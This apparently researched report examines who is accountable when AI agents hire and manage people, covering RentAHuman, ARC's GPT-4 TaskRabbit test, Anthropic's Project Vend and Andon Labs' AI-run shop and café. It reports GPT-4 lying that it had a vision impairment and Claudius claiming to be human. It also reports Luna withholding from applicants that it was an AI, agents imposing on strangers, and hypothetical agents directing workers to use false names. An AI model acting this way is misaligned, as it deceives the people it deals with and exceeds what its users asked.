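# Accountability when AI agents hire and direct human workers

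## What happens when an AI agent hires a person?

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. By 2026, agents could hire people through a marketplace, a website or app that matches people who want tasks done with paid workers. An agent can post a job there, choose among the applicants, send instructions and release the payment, and the worker may never communicate with another person. A few shops and cafés, including Andon Market, have also put an agent in charge of staff. Sometimes the work injures the worker or harms someone else. Presumably someone should be held accountable, which could mean the user who gave the agent its goal, the developer who built it, the marketplace or the worker, but it is also possible that no one is.

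Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can act on a user's behalf. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the example of a train from Paris to London, where a chatbot names the best one and an agent also buys the ticket. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide such a system into four parts: the model, the "harness" of surrounding software (which holds the standing instructions, the memory, the passwords and any approval steps), the environment in which the system acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the harness can change the results even if the model stays the same. So when an agent does something harmful, the fault may lie in the model, in the software around it, or in how much access the user gave it.

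### From a goal to a payment

A hire starts when a user gives the agent a goal and the means to achieve it, which for Krook means card details or the login to a hiring site. The agent then breaks the goal into tasks. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a holiday booking, in which the agent picks a destination, looks for rooms within the budget, books flights through a browser and downloads the boarding passes. The agent can do all of this on a computer, but many goals involve physical tasks, such as walking past a shop or collecting a parcel, and the agent can hire a person to do those.

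The purpose-made route is a channel that lets software post and manage jobs without operating the website. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A marketplace that wants agents as customers can run an MCP server, a program that lets any connected agent take actions such as searching for workers or posting a task. The protocol transmits harmful tasks as easily as harmless ones, and Zhu and Cai caution that it makes systems compatible without making the delegation trustworthy.

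RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for agents to hire people, runs such a server. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a public copy of the server's documentation, lists the actions an agent can take. The agent can register an account with a name and an email address, or ask a human operator to type in a pairing code. It posts a task with a title, a description, a price and openings for one to 500 workers. It can attach completion criteria, such as the number and resolution of photographs. When someone applies, the marketplace can notify the agent's server. The agent then reads the applications, accepts one and messages the worker through the site. Each installation has a cryptographic key that prevents others from impersonating the agent. The key identifies an account but not the person behind it, and one installation can create several accounts.

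A third party holds the pay in escrow until the worker finishes. On a standard account, the agent receives a link to a card-payment page, and the money enters escrow once somebody pays there; enterprise accounts pay after the work. On its website, RentAHuman tells customers to check the proof against the task before they approve payment. If the customer does nothing, the worker still gets paid. In one of the documentation's examples, the job has a deadline of April 1 and the money goes to the worker on April 3. A customer who objects can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides. The agent can also open a dispute.

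Other marketplaces require a person to approve the hire. OpenTrain treats an agent's request to hire as a proposal, so no contract exists and no money moves until the agent's user confirms in the app and chooses how to pay. The marketplace and the developer therefore decide where a person has to step in, at least as much as the user does. On a site without a confirmation step, a user who has given an agent their card details may first learn of a hire from a bank statement.

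It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an AI did the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman's public listings in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They point out that a human with a short script can post through a programmatic channel, while an agent using an ordinary browser looks like a human customer in the site's records.

### Mechanical Turk and what has changed

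Software that posts tasks to people is older than AI agents. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 so that companies could give small on-demand jobs to remote workers (TechSpot, 2026). Amazon advertised it as "Human intelligence through an API" (an API lets one program send requests to another). A customer's program could submit jobs in bulk, collect the results, and approve or reject each one. If the customer left a job unreviewed for 30 days, it counted as approved and the worker was paid. The service closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

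On Mechanical Turk, a person normally chose the task. Someone at a company might decide that workers should check restaurants' phone numbers, write the instructions, and have a program repeat them across thousands of listings. An AI agent receives only the goal, so it chooses the task and writes the instructions itself, and the user may not see either.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, argues that this is a new problem because no earlier tool routinely produced instructions its operator could not foresee. That seems right about the tool but a little too lenient on the operator. An operator who cannot predict a particular instruction may still know that the agent will issue instructions nobody has checked. The Law Commission makes a similar point about negligence when it says that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected".

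### The café case

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a café tells an agent to find out why a rival café is doing well. The agent pays worker A $25 to photograph the rival's delivery yard at night, and A falls on a broken step there and injures an ankle. The agent pays worker B $40 to phone the rival's supplier under a false name, and B obtains a confidential price list. The owner didn't ask for the photographs or the call, and there was nothing wrong with the goal, since businesses often study their competitors. The payments are realistic, as Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker.

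Five parties have some connection with these events.

| Party | In the café case | Usually knows | Usually controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The café owner | The goal, and whatever the agent reports back | The goal, the budget, the accounts, how closely to supervise |
| Developer | The companies behind the model and the agent product | How the system behaved in tests; little about this job | Training, standing instructions, refusals, approval steps |
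| Marketplace | The site where A and B found the work | The listing, the account, the payment; rarely the goal | Registration, screening of listings, escrow, disputes |
| Worker | A and B | The instructions and the scene; often not the purpose | Whether to accept, and how to do the job |
| Injured third party | The supplier and the rival | Nothing until afterwards | Very little |

"Developer" can refer to several companies. The Law Commission sets out seven stages in the making of an AI product, from collecting training data to monitoring the system in use, and a different company, perhaps in a different country, may handle each. These companies can influence the agent's behaviour in advance. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, write standing instructions that apply before the user types anything, and set terms of use. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*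 (2025), for example, forbids people to use the company's agent to defraud, scam or mislead others. B's phone call seems to be the kind of conduct this rule is meant to prevent. But the rule binds the user, and the café owner never asked anyone to lie, so it is disputed whether the owner "used" the agent to mislead the supplier.

The workers see little beyond their own tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar found that people who accept these tasks have no reliable way to tell whether a human, an AI agent or an automated pipeline is hiring them. An agent can also split a goal into errands so small that none of them reveals it. JURIST's commentary gives the hypothetical example of a stalker whose agent pays one stranger to note when a person leaves a building and another to note which car is outside a house at night. Each errand seems innocent by itself. A is in roughly the same position as those strangers,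 since a photograph of a yard could be for an insurer or a landlord. B's position is different because B knew that the name was false, even if B had no idea why anyone wanted the prices.

Workers do not always question their instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations. The term means the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority will carry out without thinking them over. The paper applies it to chains of delegation between AI systems, where each system passes a slightly wrong request to the next. But the idea originally described people, and a worker paid $25 for half an hour has little reason to question the customer's motives.

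The remaining people had no part in the arrangement. Zhu and Cai keep them separate from the user because they bear consequences without having delegated anything, so they need their own means of finding out what happened, contesting it and getting a remedy. The supplier fits this description. The rival is a less typical case because it was the target of the snooping but also had the broken step in its yard.

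### Who can answer, and in what sense

The agent has no row in the table because it is not a legal person. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings qualify and so do companies, but an AI agent does not, and so it cannot own the money it pays out, become a party to a contract or be a defendant in court. The Law Commission draws the practical consequence: because no one can sue or prosecute the system, a claimant or prosecutor has to find a human being or an organisation that can answer for it. (Lawrence Solum, a legal scholar, told Kaste (2026) that the law could create limited-purpose AI persons "tomorrow if someone wanted it to", while a bill in Ohio would forbid it.)

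In the café case, the $25 and the promise to pay it belonged to someone other than the agent. JURIST's commentary lists the developer, the company that owns the account and the platform as possible parties to the contract. The account holder seems the most likely party when a user has clearly told an agent to get things done. But if the agent registered its own account with only a name and an email address, A may struggle to find out who the account holder is, and the payment record may be a better way to identify them.

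To "answer" for harm, as in the café case, can mean several things. Legal liability means a court can punish someone or order them to pay compensation. Moral responsibility means someone deserves blame or credit for what happened, which usually depends on what they knew and what they could have done differently. Accountability means having to explain and justify one's conduct to the injured person, a regulator or the public.

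A court might make the café owner pay for A's ankle even though the owner was not to blame, much as employers pay for their staff's carelessness. B may deserve some blame for lying on the phone even if nobody ever sues. The developer may owe the supplier an explanation of why its product wrote an instruction to use a false name, whether or not it owes any money.

When one person delegates to another, the task, the authority to do it and accountability for the result usually go together. Tomašev and colleagues stress that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing a goal into parts, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. If a café owner sends an assistant to look into a rival, the assistant can later explain what happened, apologise, pay damages or lose the job. The owner can give an AI agent the same task and the means to act on it, such as a card and a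 login, but the agent can't pay damages of its own and has no job to lose. It may leave a log that helps explain what it did, provided that someone keeps the log and can read it.

The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for cases in which no person or company is liable for harm that an AI system causes. A "responsibility gap", a term Krook takes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 work, is wider. It exists when harm occurs and it would not be fair to hold anyone responsible. A legislature can close a liability gap by deciding who pays, but it cannot make anyone blameworthy by statute. Not every liability gap needs closing. As the Law Commission observes, people already harm one another in ways that lead to no liability, and what matters is whether a given gap defeats the purpose of imposing liability.

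The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing private law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), covers only harm that is not deliberate, so it applies more clearly to A's ankle than to B's phone call.

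## Which AI systems have already recruited or managed people?

AI systems have already hired people, and at least one had a part in dismissing someone. These cases are real, unlike the example of the café owner and workers A and B. In the best-documented ones, a company set up the arrangement as an experiment and paid the workers itself. How much the AI decided varies, and it is usually less than the headlines suggest.

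### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it probably could not yet do so. During the tests, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, and got the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

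The testers later published their own account with a partial transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, in which humans do much more than in the popular version. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The model wrote the listing, offered $20 and picked a worker from the site's list. It had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the screen to it in text.

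The worker opened the account in about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that line with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle. When a second appeared, the worker asked whether the model was a robot. In its next reasoning step, the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

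ARC Evals marks only one reasoning step in the transcript, the hint, as written by a human, so the model seems to have come up with the lie itself. But the researchers had given it a false name to use, and the worker already believed that someone called Mary was doing the hiring. The lie didn't get the model past the CAPTCHA, which had timed out by the time the model submitted the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the test to avoid pressing the worker further. The model had meanwhile left a five-star review and a 10% tip on a bill of $28.64.

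This is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do by itself. ARC Evals says it helped the agent when it got stuck on something that seemed trivial, because the tests were exploring abilities slightly beyond the models of the time. It stopped helping in later tests. OpenAI also warned that the examples in its system card, the safety part of the report, were cherry-picked. ARC's responsibility to the worker is clearer. It set the goal, paid the bill and watched the conversation as it happened, so a researcher could have corrected the lie before the worker did any more work. The worker did not know about ARC's role and could only direct questions to "Mary".

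### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in its office. It ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. According to Tech.co's *Anthropic AI Claude Pretended It Was Human During Experiment*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a web browser for placing orders and a Slack channel for talking to customers, and it could request human contract workers to stock the shop's fridge.

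Claudius could therefore direct people but did not recruit them, because its operators had arranged the labour in advance. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same division of work at seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents made all the business decisions, including those about stock, prices and suppliers. If an agent asked for help with a physical task such as restocking, Andon Labs could provide it for a fee. A worker injured while restocking a machine would presumably have raised it with Andon Labs, as with any other employer.

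According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the agent Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. It brought in more revenue in a second phase, with a newer model and better tools. Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and imposters, which matters more once an agent has staff who rely on its promises.

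### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna a budget of $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, and customers pay by picking up a telephone in the shop and talking to it. Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders thought that unlikely. The shop had not made a profit by August.

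It isn't clear whether hiring people was Luna's idea or Andon Labs'. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company's launch post, which says that the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them", but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) lists hiring workers as part of the mission Andon Labs set. The difference would matter in a dispute, because a company that tells its agent to hire has authorised the hire, whereas a company that only tells it to open a shop could try to argue that it had not. That argument would be weak here, since a manager without a body can't run a shop without staff.

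Luna posted the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and held the phone interviews itself. The Next Web reports that some applicants got an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna also did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked directly. Its stated reason was that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since this would confuse candidates and put off good ones. GPT-4 had lied in answer to a direct question, while Luna left out something that applicants would probably have wanted to know. The omission may have done more harm, though. The TaskRabbit worker lost a few minutes, whereas someone deciding whether to take a job has a strong interest in knowing who, or what, will be setting their shifts. (Whether an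 agent should have to disclose this is partly a legal question.)

Andon Labs employs Luna's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Its launch post, as quoted by Fortune (2026), promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now." That promise covers the people Luna hired but does little for an applicant whom Luna rejected after a short call, and who may not have known that an AI had made the decision.

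*On Running a Real Business*, a post published in the agent's name two weeks after the opening, describes how Luna divided decisions with the humans. Luna mostly handled supplier contacts, pricing, stock orders and staff schedules without human input. It referred broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", the post's name for the people above the agent. Asked whether it could fire employees, Luna answered "technically yes", but said it would work with them first. The post argues that what matters is whether Luna "owns the outcomes", and says it does. This is true only in a loose sense, because Andon Labs would still owe the rent and the final wages if the shop failed.

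Some of Luna's mistakes affected the staff. SFist (2026) reported that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day. The Next Web reports that the missed schedule was for the following day, and that Luna then emailed every employee asking someone to come in. When two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty was not authorised to take cash or a card. The mugs arrived broken after about two weeks of emails.

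Luna has probably run on more than one model. SFist named Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch, and The Star named Claude Opus 4.8 after the dismissal in August, although The Next Web still gave Sonnet 4.6. By December, a photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's tablet. Andon Labs most likely kept the name Luna and replaced the model. If so, the model that hired an employee may not be the one that later judged their work, and the only link between the two is whatever notes the software has kept. When a human manager is replaced, an employee can usually ask the former manager to confirm what they approved.

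### The dismissal

Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, but for weeks Luna did not apply the rule. According to Andon Labs, the handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's memory. The Star reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness.

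Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. An Andon Labs staff member told it that the employee had already had warnings, and after further prompting Luna agreed to dismissal. Humans at the company reviewed and accepted the recommendation. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna advised giving the employee the news in a conversation, so a human delivered it.

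The accounts disagree about the earlier warnings. The Next Web says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months without taking any contractual action. That is hard to reconcile with Luna having forgotten the policy and routinely forgiven the lateness. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, says that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Luna may have sent reminders after individual incidents but never issued the formal written warning that its handbook required. Or it may have issued one and then lost track of both the warning and the handbook.

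Whether there had been a formal warning affects who made the decision. If there had been none, Luna's first recommendation was correct under its own rules, and a human talked Luna out of it. If there had been one, the human was filling a gap in Luna's memory. Either way, the information that changed the outcome came from a person at Andon Labs, and Luna seems to have had no record of its own to check it against.

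Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, and *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) described it similarly. The company also admitted that it had to remind Luna to act. "Recommended" would be more accurate than "fired", because a human noticed the problem, raised the question of fit, rejected Luna's first answer and supplied the missing fact, and humans then approved the recommendation and carried it out. A human deputy in Luna's position would have understood what the boss wanted to hear. Language models are also prone to repeating back a user's preferred answer, a tendency known as sycophancy, which OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had already noted.

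Still, Luna wrote the rule that the employee broke, and it could have held to its first recommendation. Andon Labs says it had not been sure that current models would make such a decision. It also replayed the scenario with other models and reported that the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more, which suggests that the result was not specific to one model. But if the replays included the same prompts from the humans, they tested whether a model will agree to a dismissal, and it remains unclear whether any of the models would have proposed one on its own. According to TechFeed's summary, Andon Labs believes that current agents typically follow direct instructions well but are poor at acting unprompted and at retaining knowledge over long periods.

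Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have fired this person much earlier, and took this as a sign that the AI was not harsher than a human would be. But acting slowly is not always kinder to the employee. Someone whose manager overlooks lateness for weeks may reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter, and a prompt written warning might have saved the job. Plenty of human managers also let problems slide and then lose patience, though in this case the agent let the lateness slide and the company lost patience.

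Petersson also said that the company would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that he did not think it was. Andon Labs could therefore have vetoed the decision and chose not to. Responsibility for this dismissal is fairly easy to assign to the company, because it employed the worker, prompted the decision, approved it and carried it out. Responsibility would be harder to assign if the company had merely let Luna's recommendation through, and some laws on automated dismissal depend on whether a human took a real part in the decision.

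### The view from the staff

One of Luna's remaining employees, a part-timer who had been there from the start, told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to run the shop profitably. By contrast, Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting".

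Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, by Pirate Wires' count (Fortune mentions two full-time workers), so neither report is strong evidence of how people in general would feel. The two reactions may also be compatible, since a manager that rarely interferes can make a job easy, and the same worker could still be disgusted that software had any say in whether they keep it. KQED went back to the shop for a December 2026 podcast to ask the staff about the aftermath of the firing, and also questioned Luna. By then, advocates were warning about "robo-bosses".

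The part-time employee has some reason to worry about money. Andon Labs guarantees the staff's pay, but it can hardly guarantee that the shop will stay open. An agent that makes purchases like Luna's order of 1,000 toilet seat covers for one staff bathroom can put people out of work without deciding to dismiss anyone.

### The Stockholm café

In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs opened a second business, Andon Café in Stockholm, with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini model, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). It designed the menu, found suppliers and obtained permits. It also advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn, screened their CVs, interviewed them by phone and made the job offers. Fortune reports that it did all of this autonomously. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that the company wanted to see "what ethical questions arise when,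 for example, an AI employs human beings".

The café's website names Vectorview AB as the operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. That company is presumably the baristas' legal employer.

Sprudge, a coffee publication, reported that Mona often messaged the baristas on Slack outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Swedish workplaces. Mona also missed deadlines for ordering bread, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu for the day. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

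The egg incident shows what protected the staff. Mona proposed something mildly dangerous and the baristas refused, apparently without any trouble. They had secure jobs, worked together and knew that their manager was an AI that made mistakes. Worker A, alone in a dark yard with $25 due at the end of the job, had none of these advantages.

By early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Its baristas had agreed to work there, but other people had no choice about dealing with Mona. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs' description of how the agent applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit, which it could do because the service did not require BankID, the electronic identification used in Sweden. Mona enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back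 for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY".

Willison argues that it is unethical to run experiments that take time from people who never opted in, and that a human should approve any outgoing action that affects others. He compares the café with AI Village, another experiment, whose AI agents angered the programmer Rob Pike in 2025 by sending him unsolicited thank-you emails. He considers the café worse because the police and the suppliers had to do work to correct the mistakes.

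His remedy would have caught the sketch and most of the emergency emails. It would also defeat much of the purpose of the experiment, which is to find out what an agent does when nobody approves its actions first. It seems fair to ask a research company to accept that, since strangers otherwise bear the consequences. The rule would cost an ordinary business more, because the agent saves money mainly by sending emails that nobody has to read first.

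### Companies that stood behind the workers

In all of these cases an organisation stood behind the agent. The TaskRabbit worker was paid with ARC's card, although they knew the customer only as "Mary". Andon Labs put Luna's staff on its own payroll, so they could take a complaint to the people who ran the company, without having to trace an anonymous account or work out which of several companies had made a promise. The cases therefore show a lot about how agents behave as managers, but they barely test what happens when a worker is harmed and no one comes forward to take responsibility. The Next Web likewise says of Luna that the harder version of the liability question "arrives only when nobody stands behind the agent".

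Andon Labs also had unusual reasons to pay attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it. That may be unfair to the research, but the company benefits from coverage, and a story about an AI firing someone gets more coverage than one about a manager asking an AI for its opinion. Most of what is publicly known about the firing comes from Andon Labs, which employed the worker. To its credit, the company published details that weaken its headline, including the forgotten handbook and the nudge.

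Publicity probably made the staff safer too. A company that invites journalists to watch its AI manager has a strong reason to pay wages on time and review dismissals carefully. It also employs people to study what the agent does. An ordinary shop owner would buy an agent like Luna to spend less time on rotas and lateness, and might approve a recommended dismissal on a phone between other tasks, or let the agent send the dismissal message itself.

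Petersson expects AIs to run companies entirely on their own and employ humans, and this worries him. He told reporters that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that if such models could fire people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in". Agents can already hire people without a company like Andon Labs putting the workers on a payroll. On RentAHuman, the worker may know the customer only by an account name.

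## What are people asked to do on a marketplace built for AI agents?

RentAHuman has almost no competition. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched it and two smaller marketplaces of the same kind on May 31, 2026. Of the 981 listings found, 980 were on RentAHuman. By August, the two smaller sites had four open listings between them. Nearly everything the public can learn about the jobs agents give to strangers therefore comes from RentAHuman.

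Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, launched RentAHuman in early February 2026 with his co-founder Patricia Tani. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) compares the site to a bare-bones version of freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. Workers make a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. Customers can book a worker directly or post a job and wait for applications.

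Workers can be paid through a cryptocurrency wallet, the payment company Stripe or credit on the site, according to Heise's *Rent a human*. In its launch month, the site promised payment only once the agent was fully satisfied, a harsher rule than the one in its documentation, which counts a customer's silence as approval. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, notes that the documentation also provides for a human to supervise and approve payments.

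### Sign-ups and paid work

Two days after the launch, the site claimed more than 73,000 workers, but Futurism's *Meat Space* reported that only 83 profiles were visible. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* put the number of connected AI agents at 70. The claimed number of workers reached 539,000 within about two weeks, 776,000 when JURIST's commentary appeared in July, and more than 787,000 on the December home page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*. So about two-thirds of the sign-ups came in the first two weeks, when the press was covering the launch. If people had been finding steady work there, the growth would probably have lasted longer.

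The site may have far fewer real people than it claimed. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, found the site's internal data unprotected and downloaded it in February. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and none showed any bookings. In March, a security researcher found 187,714 email addresses in a similarly exposed database, according to PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*. That is about a third of the number of workers the site claimed in February, although some profiles may not have included an email address.

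A worker with zero bookings may still have been hired through a post, because the site handles direct bookings separately from posts. But Helm wrote to hundreds of users, some of whom paid $10 a month for a "verification" that was supposed to show them to agents more often, and none of them had ever received a job. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, includes Liteplo's claim of $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Two thousand verification subscriptions would bring in that amount, so the site's early income may have come mostly from people looking for work.

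Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to find work there. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he lowered his rate to $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs. One offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, but he never heard back. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. After two days he had earned nothing. The marketplace seems to lack customers who follow through, since a $40 parcel pickup that Landes describes attracted 30 applicants and still didn't get done.

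By October some people were getting paid. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that the artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", although Weiler had hired them himself. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason for the task.

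The article calls the site's success "symbolic for now", and Parolari mentions users who had few offers or trouble getting paid. The home page still advertises that agents can hire people and invites customers to let an agent choose the worker. But it now most prominently features sign-holding on busy corners, design comparisons, data collection and user testing, which a marketing department is at least as likely as an AI agent to request.

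### Who writes the posts

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar tried to measure the split between humans and agents early on. On February 20, 2026, they downloaded all 303 publicly visible posts, which went back to February 5. The home page then advertised 12,049 "bounties". The 303 posts had places for exactly that many workers, so the site was almost certainly counting places rather than posts. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* cites WIRED for requests to count pigeons and play exhibition badminton. Its figure of more than 11,000 job ads is probably also a count of places.

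The server assigns each post an identifier based on how the customer logged in. According to these identifiers, 204 posts came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through the MCP server. Mehta and Deshkumar call the last two channels programmatic. Together they account for 99 posts, or 32.7%, from 28 accounts or keys.

Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7% as a lower bound on automated posting because an agent that operates a browser counts as a website user. The share of posts that an AI thought up could be far lower than 32.7%, since a programmatic post may come from a human's script or from an agent whose user dictated the job word for word.

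The same study looked for signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic posts was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for posts made on the website, and one account published 20 posts with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many posts reused nearly the same title. A few told workers to submit results to an address that always refers to the computer of whoever uses it. Software running on the customer's machine could well have produced that instruction, but if a worker had followed it, the result would not have reached the customer. These patterns are good evidence of automation, but they fit a simple script about as well as an agent.

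A few accounts look more like agents acting on their own initiative. One named "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a programmer's code editor, posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without the programmer noticing. Another wanted someone to meet a particular person at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. A third offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Any of these could also be a person joking. Mehta and Deshkumar class malicious humans as an observed threat, agents that exceed their users' wishes as partially observed, and agents hijacked by an attacker as theoretical. The café owner's agent, which chose the night photographs and the false name by itself, belongs to the partially observed group.

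The Die Zeit investigation contradicted widely cited news reports that a bot called Memeothy had hired several people through the site. According to Artificial Studio's summary of the investigation, three people who had said the bot hired them admitted that they had contacted it first, and the deals took place in direct messages on X.

The site's labels don't reliably show whether a person or an agent posted a task. In February, 300 of the 303 posts were labelled "human", including all 99 programmatic ones. At the end of May, 779 listings remained after YeckehZaare removed advertisements and others that offered no task. Of these, 676 had a human label, 72 an agent or bot label, and 31 the label "other". The users or the site choose these labels and nobody outside can verify them, so the difference between the 72 and February's 99 programmatic posts doesn't show that agents were losing interest.

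### Ordinary tasks and the proof they require

Most of the jobs are dull. Pérez Colomé reports that marketing campaigns, creative tasks, field research and hiring were among the most frequent in the May listings. Liteplo said the site was concentrating on tasks that anyone can do. Of the 779 listings, 48.5% required some action in the physical world.

YeckehZaare focused mainly on what workers must hand over to show that they have done the job. Two people coded every listing independently and a third settled disagreements. Of the listings, 37.1% required photographs, 30.9% proof of identity, 26.6% video and 24.4% the use of a personal account. About a fifth called for work, availability or evidence on several occasions. YeckehZaare devised a scale from 0 to 5 to summarise these demands, and 56.2% of the listings scored 4 or 5. The score describes only what listings requested, and the researcher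 did not ask workers whether they minded the demands.

Requests for physical action were more common in listings with an agent or bot label (75.0%) than in those with a human label (44.7%). This is to be expected because agents have no bodies, but YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis. The 72 listings came from only 20 display names. Requests for repeated monitoring also seemed more common in the agent or bot listings, but removing one display name reversed that result.

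These demands matter for accountability because a worker may have to prove who they are and where they were, while an agent can open an account with a name and an email address. In the café case, worker A's photographs would place A in the rival's yard at a particular time, but the listing would not have to mention the café owner. If the rival complained, the police would probably find A first.

### Six kinds of abuse

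To count the posts that asked for something harmful, Mehta and Deshkumar each labelled all 303 posts independently. They first marked whether each post was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones by type of abuse, which gave six classes. They settled disagreements by discussion and counted a post as harmless if they still couldn't agree.

| Class | Posts | Median price per worker | Typical task |
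|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening online accounts in bulk for someone else |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as another person in interviews or at work |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing places, checking facts by phone, finding a person |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following or commenting on accounts for pay |
| Authentication circumvention | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time login codes |
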